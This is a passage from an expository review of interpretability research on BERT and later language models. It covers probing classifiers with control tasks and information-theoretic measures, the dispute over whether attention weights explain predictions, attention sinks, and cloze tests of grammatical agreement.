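The large multilayer probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also learn nearly any arbitrary labelling of the vocabulary. It could therefore have memorised words on the real task, though this does not prove that it did, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right. Cutting the multilayer probe's hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

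In the control task for grammatical dependencies, each word was always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The multilayer probe with 1,000 units scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that an analyst may sometimes prefer the less selective probe, because a simple one may miss some syntactic information.

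Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, a gap that had led several groups to conclude that the first layer was better at parts of speech. But selectivity was higher at the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 at the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses their identity to guess the tag. The same problem could affect the 2019 layer curves for BERT, which analysts drew without control tasks.

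Their explanation also exposes a weakness in selectivity as a measure of the probe. Control accuracy depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the vectors, so it reflects the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a language model through prompts instead of a separate classifier, ran into this problem. Its method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the study ranked it best at keeping its own learning out of the result. The study concluded that the representations may still contribute to the control score even when the labels are random.

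### Probing as a measure of information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They pointed out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, and that people also memorise a great deal when they learn a language, starting with its words. They proposed defining probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

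Let *T* be a word's part of speech and *R* its vector. The mutual information is

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In their English data, *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits. Their best probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits, so the vectors supplied at least 3.38.

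The estimate is a lower bound because nobody can compute *H*(*T* | *R*) exactly. An analyst can only train a probe and measure its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct tag. On average, this is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a poor probe underestimates the information in the vectors and a better one comes closer. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that analysts should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. On this definition, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer, so Hewitt and Liang had posed a false choice.

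The same definition leads to a result that is much more damaging to probing. It rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, which says that applying a function to data can lose information but never add any. BERT is a function of the sentence *S*, so

*I*(*T*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*))

and the vectors cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. To show that they also contain no less, Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different contexts. This is reasonable, since the space of possible vectors is so much larger than the set of sentences. It follows that some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the inequality to this function gives

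*I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*))) = *I*(*T*; *S*)

so the two quantities are equal. An encrypted copy of a sentence is a fair comparison, because it contains all the sentence's grammar for anyone who can decrypt it. The proof makes no reference to what BERT learned. It would apply just as well to a BERT with random weights, as long as its vectors were distinct, and on this measure pretraining adds nothing.

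Pimentel and colleagues say that under their definition the search for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical". The more natural conclusion is that most probers wanted to know whether BERT makes grammatical information easier to extract than it is from the raw text, which mutual information does not measure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly, but do not do so themselves.

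Their experiments used control functions as a baseline. These replace each BERT vector with one that depends only on the word and not on its context, and BERT's gain is the difference in information between the two. Compared with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, BERT gained 0.16 bits for English parts of speech and 0.55 bits for English dependency labels. For parts of speech it beat fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Basque its gain was −0.06 bits. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. The probes had failed to extract information that had to be there, so the measured gain partly reflected how easy the information was to extract.

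Pimentel and colleagues describe BERT's advantage as small, at most 12% more information than the fixed vectors. They divide the gain by the total uncertainty to get this figure. But for English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText.

Zhu and Rudzicz, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), found control tasks and control functions almost equivalent as criteria in both theory and practice, so the dispute between them mattered less than it first seemed. Pimentel also moved away from preferring the biggest probe. Later in 2020, he and a partly different group of coauthors argued in *Pareto Probing* that analysts should consider accuracy and complexity together, since a framework that ignores the trade-off between them is easy to game.

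### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020) had already proposed a way to measure ease of extraction in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, published a month before Pimentel and colleagues' paper. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors for a set of words. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message also has to include the extra bits needed to learn one.

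Their online code does this without ever sending the probe's weights:

1. The sender transmits the first small block of labels with no prediction, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
2. Both sides train identical probes on that block.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have been through the process.

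With *t*₁ labels in the first block and *p*ᵢ for the predictions of the probe trained on the first *i* blocks, the total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their vectors)

Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

Suppose there are eight words to label as singular or plural, in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If number is easy to read from the vectors, a probe trained on two words might give each correct label a probability of 0.8, and one trained on four might give each 0.95. The remaining blocks then take 0.64 and 0.30 bits, for a total of 2.94. If number is harder to read, the probabilities might be 0.5 and 0.8, for a total of 5.29 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all eight words, but the second code is longer because its probe needed more examples.

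Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each pair in the table gives the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, yet the arbitrary tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The code length reflects both how well the final probe fits the labels and how much effort it took to learn. Subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe trained on all the data from the online code length leaves the part due to learning. This part was much larger for the arbitrary tags, a difference that accuracy misses because it reflects only the final fit.

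A second method, which penalizes the probe's weights directly and removes units whose benefit does not outweigh the penalty, gave similar results. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang had to choose a small probe by hand, whereas this method finds the size during training.

Code length also distinguished trained networks from untrained ones. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy, and 95.7% when Voita and Titov randomised the weights above the word vectors. The online code was 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the randomised one. Changing only the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 for part-of-speech tagging, but left the ranking by code length unchanged.

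Measuring how many examples a probe needs largely answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection. A trained and an untrained network may contain the same information about grammar, but a probe needs fewer examples to find it in the trained one. The result still depends on the type of probe, how it learns and how much data there is, and information that is easy for that probe to extract may not be easy for BERT's own later layers to use.

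### Information the network never needed

Controls on the probe do not show whether the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed why in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on a task for which the property was useless.

Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the experiment on tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose between the three answers. They then froze the trained network and probed it for tense using sentences in both the present and the past. To rule out memorised vocabulary, they kept the words that carried tense in the probe's test set out of its training set.

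The probe was right 82.8% of the time for one recurrent network trained only on past-tense pairs, and 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when the probe tested whether the subject or object was singular or plural. A researcher who saw only the 82.8% might well have reported that the network uses tense to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

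Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with, which already distinguish "walked" from "walks". When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63%, which is still above chance. Again, it made little difference whether the training data contained only past-tense pairs.

In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this useless information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

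All these networks were simpler than BERT, and the experiment would be hard to repeat on BERT's pretraining because almost any grammatical property helps somewhat in guessing hidden words. The finding applies more directly to fine-tuned models. If a probe detects tense in a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the information may be left over from pretraining, as it was from GloVe in this experiment.

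### What a careful claim includes

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed these disputes and concluded that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support. With good controls, a probe can show that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. Showing that the model uses the property requires an intervention, and existing interventions had given mixed results. In amnesic probing, for example, removing a property that probes could read easily did not always harm BERT's predictions much. But Belinkov also cites a 2021 study by Charles Lovering and colleagues, in which models were more likely to behave in line with a property if it had a short description length. Ease of extraction may therefore be weak evidence of what a model uses.

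Suppose an analyst wants to claim that layer 8 of BERT encodes whether a subject is singular or plural. Following Belinkov's advice, the analyst would specify the model, dataset and probe, and compare the score with a lower bound, such as an untrained BERT or fixed word vectors, and an upper bound, such as a system trained specifically for the task. The analyst would also need a control suited to the property, such as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for properties of words or Ravichander and colleagues' restricted datasets for properties of sentences. To claim that the information is easy to extract, the analyst would need a measure of the probe's complexity or a description length. Voita and Titov's results are a reason to repeat the experiment with several random seeds before ranking neighbouring layers.

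Some studies of newer models include such controls. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) check their probes with random tags for each word. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses Voita and Titov's description length. These examples don't show how common the practice is, and even with a control, a probe supports only a claim about what the vectors encode.

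*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) goes further by adapting the control to its own data. It trains probes on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict whether patching (inserting a vector saved from one run of a model into another run) will succeed. Patches from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so position alone cannot explain their success. The average margin is 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

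The control is easy to weaken by accident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still recommends selectivity but describes a control task as one that gives random labels to inputs. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random label for all its occurrences. If an analyst instead drew a new label for each occurrence, the probe could learn nothing that carried over to the test sentences. Even the largest probe would then score near chance on the control, so any probe with high accuracy on the real task would look selective.

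## Attention maps, and the dispute over whether they explain anything

An analyst has to train a probe, which always leaves some doubt about whether a result comes from BERT or from the probe. Attention weights seemed to avoid this problem, because BERT computes them itself whenever it processes a text. Suppose that a head links direct objects to their verbs, and that the input is "dogs chase cats" followed by the separator token SEP. To update "cats", the head applies the same formula as in the penguin sentence, which in BERT divides each dot product by 8. With invented dot products, the calculation might go like this:

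| | dogs | chase | cats | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the query of "cats" | 8 | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Divided by 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 54.6 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Weight | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

An attention map is a grid of these weights for every pair of tokens. Researchers often took a large weight to mean that one token draws heavily on another, and would read the bottom row as showing that "cats" draws mainly on "chase". Some used maps this way to find out which relations between words a network had learned. Others used them to explain a particular answer, for example by highlighting the most heavily weighted words in a film review as the reason the network classed it as negative. The dispute that began in 2019 was mainly about this second use, but it also affects how much anyone can conclude from BERT's attention maps.

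### Heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a ready-made classifier in *What Does BERT Look At?*. For every word in a collection of parsed newspaper text, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's guess at the word's grammatical partner, excluding the special tokens CLS and SEP. Because many partners are a predictable distance apart, they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word a fixed number of places to the left or right, using the best distance for each relation. The table names heads by layer and number.

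| Relation | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

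One head found the verb for particles such as "up" in "give up" with 99.1% accuracy, but the fixed-distance rule scored 91.4%. The heads for direct objects and determiners beat that rule by much more. No head was comparably accurate for the subject-verb relation, which researchers had studied more than any other.

Head 5-4 did well on coreference. Given an expression that refers back to something, it put the most weight on a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word scored 52%, and a simple rule-based system scored 69%.

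Clark and colleagues reported the best of 144 heads for each relation, and the best of many candidates can look good by luck. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) helps to rule this out with a similar test on BERT-large. The model's best head for direct objects found 86.4% of the links, compared with 40.5% for a fixed-distance rule and 12.9% for the best head in a BERT-large with random weights, which has just as many heads to choose from. Some heads therefore do follow particular relations, and they learned to do so in pretraining.

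### No whole tree in any one head

Htut and colleagues also tried to extract complete parse trees. They treated a head's weights as the strengths of possible links between words, then used a standard algorithm to find the tree with the greatest total strength. Although they gave the algorithm the root word, the resulting trees were only slightly better than a baseline that links each word to its neighbour in a chain and was not given the root.

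In their experiments, whether RoBERTa did better than BERT depended on the extraction method. RoBERTa did worse when they took the most heavily weighted word for each relation, but better when they extracted whole trees. Rogers and colleagues caution that studies like this one leave out the special tokens. CLS may hold part of the information about a sentence's structure, in which case weights between ordinary words would not show all of it.

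The missing tree may also be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small parser that scored each possible link by a weighted sum of the attention weights from all 144 heads, in both directions. It found the correct governing word for 61% of words. Accuracy rose to 77% when the weight given to each head could also depend on the GloVe vectors of the two words. This second parser scored only 30% with attention weights from an almost entirely random BERT, so it was not learning the trees on its own. A network that used the GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention weights, scored 58%. But the parser is a trained probe, so it raises the same questions as other probes.

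In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva and colleagues estimated how many heads could be following linguistic relations at all. They labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and found five recurring patterns:

- vertical stripes, where nearly every token gives its weight to CLS or SEP;
- diagonals, where each token gives its weight to the one before or after it;
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals;
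- blocks, where tokens give weight only within their own sentence of a pair;
- everything else, which they called heterogeneous.

They then trained an image classifier on the labelled maps and applied it to versions of BERT-base fine-tuned for different tasks. Only the heterogeneous maps seemed likely to reflect linguistic structure beyond adjacency and special tokens. Their share ranged from 32% for a paraphrase task to 61% for a duplicate-question task. Rogers and colleagues later summarised this as less than 50% of heads, which is not true of every task. The figures are upper bounds on the share of maps that reflect such structure, since an irregular map may have no linguistic meaning.

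These categories can also hide heads that track linguistic relations. When Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, the candidates they found had diagonal maps. Related words are often adjacent in English, so a map alone may not show whether a head follows grammar or position.

Kovaleva and colleagues tested links between words at least two places apart, using 473 short sentences annotated for semantic roles. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, the link connects "agitated" to "he", the person who feels the emotion. Two of BERT's 144 attention heads gave such links average weights of 0.201 and 0.209, above the 99th percentile for all heads. If that percentile refers to the heads' averages, it is weak evidence, because one or two of any 144 numbers will be above it. Kovaleva and colleagues call the result limited evidence, and disabling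 either head did not reduce accuracy on any task they tried.

### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the use of attention weights to explain individual predictions. They used "explanation" to mean a faithful one, which shows why the model actually made its prediction. They argued that if attention weights provide this, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

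Most of their tests used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, answering questions about news stories and identifying diagnoses from hospital notes.

The attention weights agreed only loosely with the other measures, such as the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input. On film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.65 when a simple layer that processes each word separately replaced the recurrent network.

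To test the effect of moving the weights, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than a small margin (0.01 for classification). In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found weights that highlighted "was" instead. Both sets gave an output of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights in this review typically changed the output by 0.006. Since "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the output, Jain and Wallace concluded that highlighting either would mislead the reader. There were exceptions, such as detecting diabetes from a patient's notes, where a few words were decisive and moving weight away from them did change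 the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They deleted a vector by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to one. In their main recurrent models, deleting the vector with the largest weight usually affected the output more than deleting a random one. But for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the decision.

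They then deleted vectors in order of attention weight until the decision changed. If the ranking were good, a few deletions would be enough, but often most of the vectors had to be deleted. Deleting in order of gradient usually took fewer deletions. For every model in which the vectors contained context, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

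Context probably explains much of this. If a recurrent network has already spread the information "this review is negative" to every word's vector, any average of those vectors will also be negative, however an analyst rearranges the weights. Consistent with this, Serrano and Smith found that when each vector contained information only about its own word, decisions changed after far fewer deletions, and attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better.

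### What the tests left open

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that weights and gradients often disagree but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A network learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so replacing the weights by hand may produce a combination that no trained model has ever used. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the search had to preserve only one output number, so it would have been surprising if they had not found weights that worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention provides one explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not make it false.

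Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news-classification tasks, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score by less than one point. Shuffling weights on such a task reveals little, or as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary between ordinary models. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial ones looked less remarkable.

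Next, they trained complete adversarial models, which had to match the original model's predictions on all the training texts while using different attention weights. The models succeeded, though their weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they imposed both on a simpler network that processes each word without context. The table gives that network's F1 scores on two medical tasks and two sets of film reviews.

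| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Original recurrent model | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial model | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simpler network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversarial weights were much less useful, except on anaemia. But weights that help another network do not necessarily reflect how the first network made its decision.

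Wiegreffe and Pinter's position depends on a distinction between two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to a person and can be tested only by asking people. They think much earlier work on attention offered only plausible explanations, and that Jain and Wallace's results do not affect it. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. They concede a good deal about faithfulness, since they had confirmed that models with different attention weights can make nearly the same predictions. They say this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither supports presenting highlighted text as the reason for a prediction without further tests.

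None of these three studies tested BERT. Their models had one or two attention layers, and the studies altered only the last one, just before the output. BERT has several heads in every layer, and Serrano and Smith say that this type of attention might behave differently. Their point about context should still apply. By layer 8 the vector at "chase" contains information from the whole sentence, so a large weight on that position is not simply a weight on the word.

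Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that they had a different aim, which was to find out what BERT had learned. They considered a head that follows a grammatical relation an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it. That is a reasonable defence of their table, but attention maps still have the same limitation as probes, because BERT's predictions may not depend on a head even when it follows a relation accurately.

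### Large weights on short vectors

BERT's attention heads often give the most weight to SEP, a token that separates segments of text and has no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, with most pairs 128 tokens long and each containing two SEP tokens. If heads spread their attention evenly, each SEP would get less than 1% of it, but in layers 6 to 10 the two together received more than half.

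Clark and colleagues suggested that SEP serves as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. For example, head 8-10 puts the weight for direct objects on their verbs, but for words that are not nouns it puts most of the weight on SEP. The researchers also measured how much BERT's error on hidden words would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 upwards, where SEP starts to receive so much weight, changing that weight had almost no effect. If SEP were collecting a summary of the text for other tokens to use, heads should draw on the whole text when they update SEP, but they put more than 90% of the weight on the SEP tokens.

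This raises the question of how a token can receive most of the weight and contribute almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the answer in the other half of the calculation. A head's contribution to token *i* is

**y**ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *f*(**x**ⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the weight of token *j* in the update of token *i*, and *f*(**x**ⱼ) is the vector that the head computes from token *j* to pass on, after all its matrix multiplications. An attention map shows only α. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the whole product, ‖αᵢⱼ *f*(**x**ⱼ)‖.

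In the earlier example, suppose that the head now updates "dogs", which is not a direct object. The scores after division by 8 might be 0, 1, 0 and 4, which puts 92% of the weight on SEP. If the vector for SEP is very short, the contributions look quite different from the weights:

| | dogs | chase | cats | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.920 |
| Length of *f*(**x**) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
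| Length of the weighted vector | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.034 | 0.092 |

SEP has twenty times the weight of "chase" but contributes no more, and the head as a whole adds very little to "dogs".

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT-base, using Clark and colleagues' data. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for SEP, so heads that gave it a large weight tended to give it a short vector. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS and −0.25 for commas and full stops. These tokens all generally contributed little, which supports the "no-op" interpretation. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights were no smaller, so an attention map overstates how much BERT draws on common words.

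For the remaining tokens, weight and length were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06. The results on grammatical heads, which exclude special tokens, are therefore less vulnerable to this problem than claims about SEP. Vector length is also an incomplete measure of influence, because two long vectors in opposite directions can cancel out. It covers only one layer, and later layers may amplify what a head adds or make no use of it.

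### From SEP to attention sinks

Large language models that predict the next word show a similar pattern, usually at the first token. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in a medium-sized version of GPT-2. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues of a model with 15 billion parameters, where the average was 46.7% and one layer reached 83%. The first token is often a marker for the beginning of the text, with no content of its own.

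*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named the phenomenon the "attention sink". Software that processes very long texts can save memory by discarding the keys and values of old tokens. When it discards those of the first few tokens, the model's predictions collapse, even if those tokens are thousands of words back.

Deleting SEP from the last example shows that a token can be essential even when it contributes almost nothing. The remaining weights must still add up to one, so the weight of "chase" rises from 0.046 to 0.576 and its contribution from 0.092 to 1.15. The head now adds a large vector to a word it had barely changed. Clark and colleagues' test could not detect this because it measured the effect of small changes to one weight at a time, without shifting that weight to other tokens.

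The streaming study also trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with a special sink token at the start of every training text. The ordinary model needed several initial tokens to stay stable on long texts, while the other needed only the sink token. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Miller proposed another remedy in 2023, which adds a constant to the denominator of the attention formula so that a head can give every token a weight near zero and no longer needs a sink.

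*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, which matches what Kobayashi and colleagues found for SEP. It also finds that an ordinary word can serve as the sink if it comes first. Part of the reason may be that these models let each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token is therefore available to every later one but can draw only on itself, which makes it a stable place to put unwanted attention weight. The same work summarises an argument from *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between tokens, which might otherwise make the vectors in a deep network too similar.

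The one-way flow of information cannot fully explain attention sinks, because BERT uses context from both sides and still puts most of its attention weight on SEP in the middle layers. Diffusion language models, which also use context from both sides as they fill in a text over several steps, are a closer modern comparison. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in these models that move from step to step and often fall on mask tokens or white space. The sink token still has the smallest vector length. Sinks therefore seem to need a token with little content, but not a fixed position.

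Researchers still disagree about whether sinks are empty. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that many heads devoted to the sink do little for the model's tasks, although removing the initial marker can do serious damage. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink contains structured, global information that affects the output. This resembles the idea that Clark and colleagues rejected for SEP. Not every sink can contain information about the particular input. In a model that reads only from left to right, a fixed marker in first place has the same vector whatever text follows. Later sinks, such as those on uninformative patches of an image, can collect information from the tokens before them. SEP in BERT could in principle collect it from the whole text, so the case for calling it a no-op depends on measurements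 of what heads put into it and take out.

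## Fill-in-the-blank tests of grammar, facts and stereotypes

A cloze test shows directly what BERT predicts, which probes and attention maps do not. The analyst removes a word from a sentence and records which words the model predicts for the blank. BERT learned by filling blanks, so the test needs no labelled examples or further training. The predictions come from BERT's original output layer, so a probe could not have supplied the answer.

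BERT gives every entry in its vocabulary a score. It then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, as in the attention formula.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, list BERT-large's three most likely words for "Birds can ___":

| Word | Log probability | Probability |
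|---|---|---|
| fly | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| sing | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| talk | −2.8 | 0.06 |

An analyst can score this item by checking whether the expected word, "fly", comes first, or by choosing two words in advance and comparing their probabilities. BERT passes either way, and it rates "fly" about ten times as likely as "talk". The comparison is easier to pass, because a model can rank the right word above a particular wrong one while giving both a tiny probability. Comparing two words suits grammar, where many words could fill a blank but only one form of a given verb is correct.

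### Singular and plural verbs

In early 2019, Goldberg's *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* tested BERT on sentences with the verb hidden, comparing the scores it gave the verb's singular and plural forms. For example, "have" should score higher than "has" in "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway, ___ anti-dyspeptic effects", although the two nearest nouns are singular. Goldberg expected BERT to do badly because a Transformer's only built-in information about word order is the position vectors added to its input. On sentences that Tal Linzen and colleagues had collected from Wikipedia, BERT-base chose the right form 97% of the time, both with one misleading noun between subject and verb and with four.

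Jawahar and colleagues' probe for subject-verb agreement did worse than chance on sentences with four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb, even in BERT-base's best layer. BERT's own predictions were right in nearly all of Goldberg's 254 sentences of that kind, so the probe's failure is weak evidence of what BERT can do.

Familiar word combinations might still have helped BERT, since words like "dogs" and "bark" often appear together. Goldberg therefore also tested it on nonsense sentences, in which earlier researchers had replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. BERT-base scored 83% on these and BERT-large 80%, where guessing would give 50%. The 14-point drop for BERT-base suggests that word associations contributed to the first result, but most of the ability remained without them.

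A third set consisted of artificial sentence pairs by Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen, who had already tested a recurrent network and human volunteers on them. The table gives the percentage correct for some of the constructions.

| Construction | BERT-base | BERT-large | Recurrent network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Verb inside a reported statement | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |
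| Across a prepositional phrase | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Across an object relative clause | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
| "Himself" or "themselves" across a relative clause | 80 | 76 | 55 | 87 |

BERT did about as well as people on several of the harder constructions, and the larger BERT model was often no better than the smaller one. BERT's results are not directly comparable with the recurrent network's, because BERT had trained on more text and Goldberg had to drop verbs that BERT's vocabulary splits into pieces. More importantly, BERT could use the words after the verb.

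Those words can give the answer away. In "penguins ___ flightless birds", the plural "birds" points to "are" even without the subject. Goldberg excluded "is" and "are" from the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences for this reason. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) notes a similar problem in French, where an article shows whether a hidden noun is plural. That study extended Goldberg's work to other types of agreement and, according to *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020), to 26 languages. BERT still did well, but its accuracy declined slightly as the related words got farther apart and distracting nouns increased.

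### Five methods, one piece of grammar

Researchers have also tested grammar beyond agreement, and with methods other than cloze tests. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, applied five methods to the same phenomenon to see whether the results would match. They chose words such as "any" and "ever", which English mostly allows only in negative sentences, questions and a few other settings. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The word must also fall within the negation's scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to, which is why "Any cookies haven't been eaten" sounds wrong.

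Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences covering nine grammatical settings that permit words like "any" and "ever". They varied whether the sentence contained one of these words, whether it contained a licensor (the word that permits them, such as "not"), and whether "any" or "ever" was within the licensor's scope.

| Method | Result for BERT-large |
|---|---|
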